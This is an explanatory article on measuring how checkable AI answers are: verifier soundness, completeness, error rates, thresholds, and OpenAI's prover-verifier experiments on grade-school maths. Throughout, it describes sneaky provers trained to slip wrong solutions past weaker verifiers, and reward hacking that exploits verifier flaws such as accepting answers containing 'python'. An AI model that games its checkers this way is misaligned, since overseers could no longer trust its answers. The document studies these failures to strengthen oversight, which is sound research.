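# Measuring checkability: verifier soundness, completeness and checking accuracy

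## Completeness, soundness and checking accuracy

An AI system's answer is *checkable* if a less capable judge can accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In research on checkability, the *prover* is the model that produces a solution with its reasoning, such as a worked answer to a maths problem. The *verifier*, usually the smaller or weaker model, reads the problem and the solution, then scores, accepts or rejects the solution. A *human checker* does the same job, usually under a time limit.

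Language-model agents already search for proofs in mathematics and software, and human experts or formal tools check the results (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*). A formal tool such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, settles whether a proof written in that language is correct. But most reasoning is in ordinary prose. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a user may receive an argument they could not have produced themselves and be unable to tell from reading it whether to accept its conclusion.

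A good benchmark score does not establish that a particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that figure is an average over many questions, and the model could still be wrong on his. He could ask for an explanation, but the model might convince him of a wrong answer.

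The experiments on language models mostly start from a 2024 OpenAI paper by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The researchers are interested in *legibility*, or how easily a reader can follow a solution and spot its errors. They formally define one part of it, checkability, and concede that this may not capture everything people mean by legibility. They use small models as stand-ins for human checkers, partly because models are cheaper and partly because experimenters can vary the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between prover and verifier, by choosing models trained with more or less computing power.

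### Where the two conditions come from

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, described a way of proving statements by conversation. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. The exchange is an *interactive proof* if it is complete and sound. It is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability.

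Shu and colleagues give a standard example in which a prover claims that two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one graph, shuffles the labels on its points and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the copy could equally have come from either graph, so any prover will guess right only half the time. After twenty rounds, a false claim has less than one chance in a million of being accepted. This argument covers every possible prover, so it doesn't require testing particular dishonest ones.

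Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, applied the two conditions to machine learning, using trained neural networks as both prover and verifier. They restated completeness as the possibility of perfect recall, meaning that there is a prover that can help the verifier answer yes in every case where yes is correct. They restated soundness as a guarantee of perfect precision, meaning that no prover can get the verifier to answer yes where yes is wrong.

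### The definitions for language models

Kirchner and colleagues start from problems with a known answer. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Write $x$ for a problem, $\pi(x)$ for the prover's solution and $v$ for the verifier's judgement, where 1 is full acceptance and 0 is rejection. Checkability then has two parts:

- *Completeness.* For every problem $x$, the solution $\pi(x)$ is correct and $v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$.
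- *Soundness.* For every prover $\pi'$ from the same model family and every problem $x$, if $\pi'(x)$ is incorrect then $v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$.

The phrase "from the same model family" narrows the classical soundness condition, which covers every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size and architecture, trained in a certain way, so they only need a verifier that withstands the kind of model people will ask for answers. As a result, a verifier that is sound against one family may fail against the next, larger one.

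Neural networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues study a relaxed version of each. They reward a *helpful prover* for correct and convincing solutions, and a *sneaky prover* for incorrect and convincing ones. Relaxed completeness means that the helpful prover solves most problems and the verifier accepts most of its correct solutions. Relaxed soundness means that the verifier accepts few incorrect solutions when the sneaky prover has had a limited amount of optimisation against it. A verifier with a low rate of false acceptance after a short attack may have a high one after a long attack, so the figure means little without a description of the attack.

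### Should the prover have to be right?

Completeness as Kirchner and colleagues define it combines two demands, that the prover gets the answer right and that the verifier accepts it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to the combination. In their version, completeness only requires that *if* the prover's solution is correct, the verifier accepts it:

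$$\text{for every } x: \quad \pi(x) \text{ correct} \implies v(x, \pi(x)) = 1.$$

They separate out whether the prover is always correct and call this property correctness. They also drop the restriction to one model family, so soundness covers every incorrect solution anyone could write.

Suppose a prover solves 60% of problems, and the verifier accepts all of its correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution, whoever wrote it. This prover fails the completeness condition of Kirchner and colleagues on the other 40% of problems because it does not know the answers, but it is perfectly checkable by Kim and Lee's definition. Kim and Lee argue that a model can realistically be wrong on some problems while giving correct, checkable proofs on others, and that a definition of checkability should allow for this.

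Kim and Lee have the stronger argument about measurement. A combined figure can hide whether the prover or the verifier needs improvement. If a prover is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions, then 54% of problems end with a correct, accepted solution. A prover that is right 90% of the time, paired with a verifier that accepts only 60% of its correct solutions, also gives 54%, but the first pair needs a better prover and the second needs a better verifier.

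Kirchner and colleagues' older definition has the advantage of ruling out the useless pairing of a prover that is never right with a verifier that rejects everything. This pair is complete in Kim and Lee's sense, because the prover has no correct solutions for the verifier to reject, and it is trivially sound. Anyone who adopts Kim and Lee's separated definition therefore has to report the prover's accuracy too. The relaxed conditions of Kirchner and colleagues can already accommodate this, since they mention the prover's pass rate and the verifier's recall separately.

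The choice of definition also affects what researchers train a model to do. Kirchner and colleagues found that training a prover to be checkable made it somewhat less accurate than training it for correctness alone, a loss called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss by training a *solver* purely for correctness, then training a *translator* to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the final answer. On 1,024 held-out grade-school maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A prover that they trained to be correct and checkable at once, using a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues, was right 22.3% of the time.

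This shows that translation can preserve accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the translated solutions are easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no test with human checkers. They used small models that were old by 2026 (a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator, and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion as verifier). They also note that the 22.3% may be partly due to the combined prover having no reasoning stage before it wrote its proof.

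### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

When a verifier is imperfect, completeness and soundness become error rates. Each accept-or-reject judgement has four possible outcomes. For example, a verifier might judge 1,000 solutions, half of them correct, and accept 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones.

| | Solution is correct | Solution is incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
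| Verifier accepts | 450 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 550 |
| Verifier rejects | 50 (false negatives) | 400 (true negatives) | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The usual summary figures all come from these four cells:

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | Share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts | 450 / 500 = 90% |
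| False positive rate | Share of incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts | 100 / 500 = 20% |
| True negative rate | Share of incorrect solutions that the verifier rejects | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| Checking accuracy | Share of all judgements that are right | 850 / 1,000 = 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the true positive and true negative rates | (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85% |
| Precision of acceptance | Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 450 / 550 = 82% |

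The true positive rate, the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, is the measured counterpart of completeness in Kim and Lee's sense. The false positive rate, the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts, is the measured counterpart of soundness, with a large reservation about who wrote the incorrect solutions. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, so it is the relevant measure for a user who has just seen a solution pass.

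The same arithmetic applies to a human checker. Zhang and colleagues model a person who can make mistakes while checking, and they set separate limits on accepting a false claim and on failing to accept a true one. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish these errors. On a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, a checker who accepts everything and one who rejects everything both score 50%, although their errors are dangerous in different ways.

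### How the share of correct solutions changes the figures

In the example accuracy and balanced accuracy coincide, and precision is close to both. That is an accident of the even split. Keep the same verifier, with exactly the same two error rates, and change only how many of the 1,000 solutions are correct:

| Share correct | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Checking accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision of acceptance |
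|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 89% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 85% | 85% | 82% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 81% | 85% | 33% |

With a strong prover, 98% of accepted solutions are correct. With a weak prover, or one given problems much too hard for it, two out of three accepted solutions are wrong. The verifier's error rates are the same in the bottom row, but there it receives nine incorrect solutions for every correct one, so the 20% of incorrect solutions it accepts outnumber the 90% of correct solutions it accepts.

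In symbols, let $p$ be the share of correct solutions, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,t + (1-p)(1-f), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The second formula is easier to use in odds form. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by $t/f$, which is 4.5 for this verifier. Even odds become 4.5 to 1 (82%), odds of 9 to 1 become 40.5 to 1 (98%), and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2 (33%).

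In the top row, the verifier's checking accuracy is 89%, but accepting every solution without reading it would score 90% on the same set. At these error rates, accepting everything is more accurate than using the verifier whenever more than eight ninths of the solutions are correct. Similarly, when only 10% are correct, rejecting everything scores 90%, while the verifier scores 81%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because accepting everything and rejecting everything both score 50%, whatever the proportion of correct solutions. It is therefore better for comparing verifiers across provers of different strength, but it does not show how far to trust an accepted solution in a particular setting.

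Many experiments deliberately fix the proportion of correct solutions. Kirchner and colleagues, for instance, balance correct and incorrect solutions when they compare how well verifiers pick out right answers from provers with different pass rates. This is sensible for the comparison, but a precision figure from a balanced test set should be recalculated before it is applied to a different mix. A verifier with 82% precision on the balanced set would have 33% precision where one solution in ten is correct.

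Anil and colleagues could treat perfect precision and a zero false positive rate as the same guarantee because each implies the other, as long as the verifier accepts something. Once the false positive rate is above zero, it can be low while precision is also low.

The difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected solutions also depends on the share of solutions that are correct. For the verifier in the example, it is 71 percentage points when half the solutions are correct and 32 points when a tenth are. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses this difference to test a language-model verifier. It does not claim formal soundness, because such a verifier may wrongly accept or reject solutions when it works near the limit of its competence. The difference nearly vanished on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and the paper attributes this to the verifier lacking the necessary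 knowledge. That is plausible, but the difference can be expected to shrink on harder questions even for an equally good verifier, because fewer solutions are correct. Separating the two causes requires the verifier's true and false positive rates.

### Thresholds

Many verifiers give a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and the experimenter picks a *threshold* above which a score counts as acceptance. Raising the threshold makes the verifier accept fewer incorrect solutions, but also fewer correct ones. The verifier's true and false positive rates therefore depend on the threshold, and any single pair of rates describes the verifier only at the threshold used.

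Suppose the example's 90% and 20% come from a middle threshold, and a lenient and a strict threshold give the rates below. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | Accuracy, 90% correct | Accuracy, 50% correct | Accuracy, 10% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 50% | 93.2% | 74.0% | 54.8% |
| Middle | 90% | 20% | 89.0% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
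| Strict | 70% | 5% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |

The threshold with the best accuracy changes with the share of correct solutions. When 90% are correct, the verifier that was earlier less accurate than blind acceptance becomes more accurate at the lenient threshold, scoring 93.2%. When only 10% are correct, the strict threshold raises precision from 33% to 61%.

Accuracy is not always the right goal, because it counts a wrongly rejected solution and a wrongly accepted one as equally bad. If a wrong rejection only makes the prover try again, while a wrong acceptance puts faulty code into use, a strict threshold is the right choice even where it lowers accuracy. When two papers report different false positive rates for their verifiers, readers also need the true positive rates to tell whether the verifier with the lower rate is harder to fool or only stricter.

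The way a verifier is trained can also affect whether one threshold works equally well across problems. Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs mainly on comparisons, teaching it to score a correct solution higher than an incorrect one to the same problem. Adding a constant to all the scores for one problem would not change this part of the training objective, and only a second, weaker term pulls scores back towards zero. The same score may therefore mean different probabilities of being correct on different problems, so a single threshold could be strict on one and lenient on another. This does not affect the ranking of solutions to the same problem. Kirchner and colleagues found in early tests that training on separate right-or-wrong labels led to much the same overall behaviour, and they kept the comparisons for engineering convenience.

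Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a person who questions a model step by step and accepts its claim after enough checks have passed, so that the number of checks acts as a threshold. Each additional check makes the person more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one because the model answered badly or the person made a mistake.

### A measured rate and a claim about every adversary

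In the earlier example, the verifier accepted 100 of 500 incorrect solutions. This 20% is its acceptance rate for incorrect solutions of the kind in the sample. If the sample came from a prover making honest mistakes, 20% may be a fair forecast for further honest mistakes, but it doesn't predict how often the verifier will accept mistakes from a prover that is looking for ones that pass.

A very crude attack is enough to show this. The prover writes ten different incorrect solutions to each problem and submits the one with the highest score. If each has an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one of the ten will pass on $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, of problems. With twenty attempts, the figure is 99%. These figures overstate the success of random attempts, because real solutions aren't independent and a verifier that rejects one wrong answer to a problem will often reject the others. However,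 a trained sneaky prover learns which errors the verifier misses instead of sampling at random.

A larger sample does not close the gap. If the verifier rejected all 500 incorrect solutions, we could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below about 0.6%, but only for solutions drawn from the same source. Zhang and colleagues warn that good average performance can hide systematic failures, and they cite the finding that language models acting as judges favour answers based on position, length or whether they wrote the answers themselves. A test set in which wrong answers are no longer than right ones would never reveal a bias towards long answers, but a prover rewarded for passing the verifier might well find it.

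Amit and colleagues define worst-case guarantees for the verifier and an average-case guarantee for the prover. The verifier's completeness and soundness hold for every input. Soundness also holds against every prover, up to a *soundness error* $s$, the highest probability with which any prover can get any incorrect answer accepted. The prover's *verifiability* is the probability, over problems drawn from some distribution, that its own answer passes the verifier. Amit and colleagues say that this is the same requirement as the relaxed completeness of Kirchner and colleagues. Their paper was retitled *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* when it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

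If a prover's answers pass with probability $\beta$ and the verifier's soundness error is at most $s$, the prover is correct with probability at least $\beta - s$. For example, a prover that passes 90% of the time against a verifier with a soundness error of 1% is correct at least 89% of the time. Calculating this bound doesn't require any labelled answers from that prover.

A measured false positive rate cannot replace $s$ in the inequality. Suppose a prover has learned which errors the example's verifier overlooks, so that all its answers are wrong and 80% of them pass. Subtracting the measured 20% would imply that the prover is right at least 60% of the time, when it is never right. The inequality needs a bound that also holds for this prover, but the 20% was measured on other people's mistakes.

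Adversarial testing gives some evidence of soundness, since each failed attack rules out one way of fooling the verifier. It can't prove perfect soundness, however many incorrect solutions the verifier rejects, and a single accepted one refutes it. Kirchner and colleagues describe their own attacks as far from complete and say there is no simple way to establish that a verifier withstands all sneaky provers, even within one model family. They compare verifiers by how much optimisation it takes to fool them. Amit and colleagues have in mind hand-written algorithms, whose soundness error a person has bounded by analysing the algorithm.

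## Attacks on small verifiers in OpenAI's grade-school maths experiment

Kirchner and colleagues established a method for testing how hard it is to fool a language-model verifier. They trained small verifiers to recognise correct solutions to grade-school maths problems. They then trained a much larger prover to write wrong solutions that the verifiers would score highly, and counted the training steps it needed to succeed.

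Kim and Lee later ran their version of the prover-verifier game on openly available models. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) generalised the game to longer exchanges and several provers, and showed that the one-message format used by Kirchner and colleagues has theoretical limits. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" tries to get single wrong steps past a critic. Several 2026 papers study *reward hacking*, in which a model in training learns to earn reward from a verifier's mistakes. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that prover-verifier games have mainly been used to train models to write checkable answers. Kirchner and colleagues were also more interested in the solutions than in the verifier.

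### Attacking a frozen verifier

These attacks have a precedent in a 2021 paper by Anil and colleagues, who warned against judging a verifier by its accuracy during training. A verifier could be accurate without checking anything if it learned some quirk of the prover's messages that happened to go with the right answer. So they stopped training the verifier and gave the prover more resources. In one test they trained the prover for another 500 steps. In the other they directly adjusted the prover's message, which was a list of numbers, to make the verifier's score as high as possible.

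They tried this on two small tasks. In the first, the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and sends one of 16 symbols, and the verifier must work out the digit from the symbol alone. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers 1, whichever digit the prover saw. It isn't allowed to send the symbol "1" when the digit is 0, so receiving "1" proves that the digit is 1, and a sound verifier answers 1 only when it receives that symbol.

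The second task uses a 10-by-10 image containing one plus sign, either red or blue. The prover always argues for blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, and the prover's message specifies where. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier learned to reject that patch.

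For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained other verifiers alongside a cooperative prover that always argued for the true answer.

| Verifier's training partner | Task | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, further-trained prover | False claims rejected, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prover | Symbols | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial prover | Plus sign | 100% | 100% | 99% |
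| Cooperative prover | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rejection figures that Anil and colleagues label "precision" are true negative rates, which their captions also call "specificity". Precision doesn't fit the numbers, because a verifier that accepts every true claim is right about some of what it accepts and so can't have zero precision. The 99% therefore corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1%.

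By contrast, the cooperative verifiers, which had been trained only with honest provers, accepted every false claim when the prover was optimised to persuade them. The near-perfect figures for the plus-sign task are a best case. Performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four training runs. They also acknowledge that their optimiser may have missed incorrect proofs that the verifier would accept.

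### How the verifiers were trained

An attacker can't change a written solution by a tiny amount, as it can a list of numbers, so Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover with reinforcement learning. The prover writes solutions, receives a reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the kind that receives higher rewards. The problems came from the grade-school word problems used in OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), plus 100,000 more that ChatGPT generated.

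In each round of training, the verifier first learns from correct and incorrect solutions by earlier provers, and the prover then trains against it. One model acts as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. When sneaky, it is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The resulting solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) explains that the same exploit then no longer works, so the prover has to look for another.

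Both models restart from their original weights in every round, and the verifier's size and amount of training stay the same. A verifier from round 4 therefore differs from one from round 0 only in the mix of solutions it learned from.

During this training, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to learn to write convincing wrong solutions. This suggests that the verifier was becoming more sound, but the sneaky and helpful provers shared one set of weights, so learning to be helpful might have slowed the sneaky prover down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers only to be sneaky.

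### Three attacks

The three attacks differ in what they reward.

| Attack | Reward for a wrong solution | Reward for a correct solution | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed relative convincingness | Its margin above the average score for that problem, or −1 if below average | Minus that margin, or −1 if below average | 95% of solutions are wrong, and wrong ones score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones |
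| Correctness-gated convincingness | The verifier's score | A fixed penalty of −2 | The same |
| Goodharting | The verifier's score | The verifier's score | Fewer than 20% of solutions are correct |

The first attack uses the same reward as the main training runs, so it mostly tests whether the shared weights mattered. This reward prioritises convincing the verifier over being wrong, since any solution with a below-average score gets the same penalty whether it is right or wrong. The second attack prioritises wrong solutions, and tests whether the verifier can withstand a kind of pressure it did not face in training.

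The third attack is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The prover gets no extra reward for being wrong, so if the verifier reliably gave its highest scores to correct solutions, this attack would train the prover to solve problems correctly. When the prover's accuracy instead falls below 20%, the verifier is giving high scores to many wrong solutions. Resistance to this attack is weaker evidence of soundness, because there may be many convincing wrong solutions that the prover has no incentive to find.

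A verifier's scores have no natural pass mark, so the first two criteria compare wrong solutions with correct ones from the same round. They compare averages, which makes it quite hard for an attack to succeed. Suppose every correct solution scores 2, while 30% of the wrong ones score 3 and the rest score −1. The wrong solutions average 0.2, so by these criteria the attack has not yet succeeded. But a user who accepted every solution scoring 2 or more would accept 30% of the wrong ones.

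### Steps until an exploit

Kirchner and colleagues ran the attacks on verifiers of several sizes over five rounds of training, numbered 0 to 4. They measure the capability gap by giving each verifier's size as a fraction of the computing power used to pretrain the prover. Other researchers compare how often each model solves the same problems.

The attacks generally took longer to succeed in later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the attacks, signed relative convincingness and goodharting, could still exploit verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

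At round 0, the verifier had seen only the original prover's ordinary mistakes. After one round of deceptive examples, an 8,000-step attack could not find exploits in the larger verifiers. In the runs behind this comparison, the prover had 4,000 steps in each training round, half the length of the longest attack.

The wrong solutions that did get through became less obviously wrong over the rounds. One high-scoring example from early in round 1 answers a question about lemonade sales by discussing what the word "lemonade" means. By round 3, a solution about the cost of paint is orderly throughout but divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concludes that four gallons are needed instead of three and that each person pays $100 instead of $75. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion became more valid over the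 rounds, while the worst portion stayed very poor. Less of each solution was wrong, and people also found the later ones harder to judge.

Because of the 8,000-step cut-off, a verifier that would have failed at step 8,100 gets the same result as one that would never have failed. By round 1, the verifiers with a hundredth of the compute had already reached the cut-off without failing, so these attacks can't show whether rounds 2 to 4 made them any sounder.

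A training step is also not a standard unit of effort, because how much the prover learns in one depends on its size, the number of solutions it writes and the learning rate. Kirchner and colleagues used OpenAI's default settings for most of these, and an attacker who tuned them might need far fewer steps. The sneaky prover also has to work out the right answer, at least implicitly, to avoid it. Kim and Lee give their sneaky model the right answer, which should make its attack stronger. Their model also needed more steps in the second round than in the first, so the basic pattern appeared again with different models.

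Kirchner and colleagues trained a separate set of verifiers using only the goodharting reward. Over the rounds, these verifiers generally became harder to exploit by goodharting, though those of one size became somewhat easier to exploit. They became more robust to the other two attacks in only some cases.

### Choosing the best of many solutions

Kirchner and colleagues' second test of the verifier is *best-of-n* selection, which involves no attacker. They generate n solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest verifier score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* used this method to get more right answers. Its drawback as a test of the verifier is that a strong prover makes selection easy. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, picking one at random works 95% of the time.

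The balanced version removes this advantage. For each test problem, Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions from the helpful prover of a given round and used them to build a set of n solutions, half correct and half incorrect. They then measured how often the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. Random choice would be correct 50% of the time at any n. The verifiers did better in later rounds.

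With n = 2, the test measures how often a correct solution outscores an incorrect one to the same problem. As n grows, the result depends increasingly on the highest-scoring incorrect solutions. For example, a verifier that ranks 99% of incorrect solutions below every correct one, but gives the other 1% its top score, picks correctly from a pair 99% of the time. It picks correctly from a set of 200 only if none of the 100 incorrect solutions gets the top score, which happens 37% of the time.

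Balancing excludes any problem for which the prover hasn't written enough solutions of both kinds. A set of 1,000 would require 500 right and 500 wrong out of 2,560, which leaves out problems that the prover solves less than about 20% or more than about 80% of the time. Losing the hardest problems is serious, because false acceptances do the most damage where nearly all the solutions given to the verifier are wrong.

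The set of qualifying problems also changes as the prover improves, so comparisons between rounds are partly comparisons between different problems. Each round pairs a new verifier with a new helpful prover, so the higher scores could mean that the verifier got better at checking or that the prover's solutions became easier to check. The distinction hardly matters for checkability as a property of the pair, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the verifier with a different prover.

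### Why neither measure gives a false positive rate

Relaxed soundness requires a low false positive rate on adversarial solutions. The steps-to-exploit and balanced best-of-n measures are related to that rate, but neither determines it.

The reason is easiest to see with best-of-n, because the verifier's scores may sit at different levels on different problems. Here is an invented extreme case:

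| | Correct solutions score | Wrong solutions score |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5 | 4 |
| Problem B | 1 | 0 |

This verifier is perfect at best-of-n for any n. But a threshold low enough to accept the correct solutions to B also accepts every wrong solution to A. With equal numbers of each, the false positive rate is 50%. Raising the threshold above 4 reduces that rate to zero but makes the verifier reject every correct solution to B. The training objective includes a term that pulls scores towards zero, so the real verifiers' scores probably shifted much less between problems, but best-of-n results can't show by how much.

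The attacks show how much training it took for wrong solutions to score as high as correct ones, but not how many would have passed a given threshold along the way. Kirchner and colleagues could easily have added this, since they know the right answers. They could have set the threshold at which a verifier accepts, say, 90% of the helpful prover's correct solutions, then plotted the share of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions above it after every thousand steps. The plot would show whether a verifier that lasted 8,000 steps was accepting 1% or 40% of wrong solutions by the end.

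*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper, tracks verifier errors during optimisation. A weak verifier rewards a model for meeting items on a checklist, and a panel of stronger models checks the verifier's verdicts. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of newly credited items that the panel rejects. On medical questions, it started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points over training, for models of three different sizes. Because the rate covers only items the verifier accepted, it is closer to one minus precision than to a false positive rate.

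*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, similarly recommends scoring the trained model's behaviour with both the verifier used in training and a panel of verifiers that it never trained against. A model that has only learned to satisfy the training verifier will do badly with the panel. The survey also says that agreement rates overstate a verifier's value for training when they are measured without any search against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which generates test cases to find flaws in verifiers, reports a false positive rate of zero for its strict verifier, but limits that claim to those cases.

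### Why a 2% false positive rate is not soundness

Repeated attempts, which quickly defeat a verifier with a false positive rate of 20%, still work at 2%. If each of 100 wrong solutions to a problem passes independently, at least one gets through with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

A much lower false positive rate only delays the first accepted error as more solutions are sampled. If all 2,560 solutions that Kirchner and colleagues drew for a single problem were wrong, a verifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would accept at least one of them about 92% of the time.

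These figures again assume that attempts are independent. A verifier can have an average false positive rate of 2% because it accepts 2% of wrong solutions to every problem, or because it accepts every wrong solution to 2% of problems and none to the rest. In the second case, a hundred attempts at a problem work no better than one, because the verifier rejects every wrong solution to the other 98% of problems. Real verifiers presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the average rate does not show where.

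Repeated attempts cause problems even when nobody is trying to deceive the verifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied having a model rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. If faulty programs sometimes pass the tests, more attempts cannot reduce the chance that a passing program is faulty, so accuracy has a limit that more computing power cannot raise. When they accounted for the harm of accepting faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

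A prover can exploit a verifier's errors more effectively by training against it than by guessing repeatedly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, describes a verifier with a flaw that made it accept wrong answers containing the word "python". Training a model against this verifier cut the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. If the model's ordinary answers had rarely contained the word, a test on those answers would have measured a false positive rate close to zero.

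Some flaws do less damage. When the verifier could be triggered by opening with "Certainly", the model still solved 64.3% of problems. When a flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it, because the extra reward was too small. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one model against several faulty verifiers while an exact verifier tracked the true score, and its results were consistent with these. Models exploit mistaken approvals of behaviour they can reach. Two verifiers with the same average error rate can therefore perform very differently under attack, depending on whether the prover can find the errors and how reliably those errors earn reward.

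The usual way of training a verifier does little to prevent these attacks. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish between minimising a verifier's average error and minimising its worst-case error. Minimising average error is far more common in machine learning, but a prover can still fool a verifier that has a very low average error by giving it particular wrong answers.

### How large the verifier should be

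Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier used in training, from one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to an equal amount. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it failed in different ways at the two ends of the range.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. One solution to a question about a family's ages opens with repeated promises to "define some useful concepts" and ends by adding dollar amounts. The verifier was apparently too small to give the prover enough guidance about what a correct solution looks like.

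When the prover and verifier were the same size, the provers solved problems well, but their solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. If so, a larger verifier is more capable, but the prover can also better predict its mistakes.

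The researchers do not claim that either failure is unavoidable. They suspect the failures have real causes, but cannot rule out poorly chosen training settings. The most important setting was the mix of solutions from earlier rounds in the verifier's training data. They tuned this mix for only one verifier size, a thousandth of the prover's compute, and used it for all the others, so the verifiers at the extremes of size may have failed partly because their settings were not tuned for them.

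The tuning also affects how to interpret the successes. Kirchner and colleagues chose the mix according to whether robustness in training increased over the rounds, so an increase for verifiers of the tuned size partly reflects that choice, though the separate attacks offer some check on it. The verifiers with a hundredth of the compute resisted those attacks better with a mix chosen for a smaller model, which makes their result somewhat more convincing.

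Goodharting training gave similar results. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the attack failed within 8,000 steps. Mid-sized verifiers, with three thousandths to a hundredth of the prover's compute, gained most from repeated rounds, and a verifier as large as the prover gained less.

Kirchner and colleagues give only ratios, for models from the GPT-4 family on one fairly easy set of problems, so their figure of a hundredth isn't a general rule for choosing a verifier. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute might be able to check grade-school sums but not follow a proof in number theory. Kim and Lee's verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as their solver, and in an early trial a verifier a third of that size brought little improvement in legibility. Their parameter ratios can't be compared directly with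 Kirchner and colleagues' compute ratios, because parameter counts leave out how much data each model trained on.

Crude tricks can also fool large verifiers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested verifiers against a fixed set of these, including gibberish, empty symbols and text posing as instructions. Within one model family, the tricks fooled the largest verifier less often on average than the two smaller ones, but some still worked on it, and the rate at which it was fooled was not the lowest for every trick.

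### Style as a shortcut

A verifier can also appear to improve by learning which kind of prover wrote a solution. In every round after the first, its training data includes solutions from helpful provers, which are mostly correct, and from sneaky provers, which are mostly wrong. If the two kinds of prover write in recognisably different styles, the verifier can do well by recognising the style, which is the "tell" that worried Anil and colleagues.

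To see how easy this would be, Kirchner and colleagues trained a *discriminator*, a very small model that predicts whether the helpful or the sneaky prover wrote a solution. They trained a new one for every 400 steps of prover training. They scored each discriminator by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

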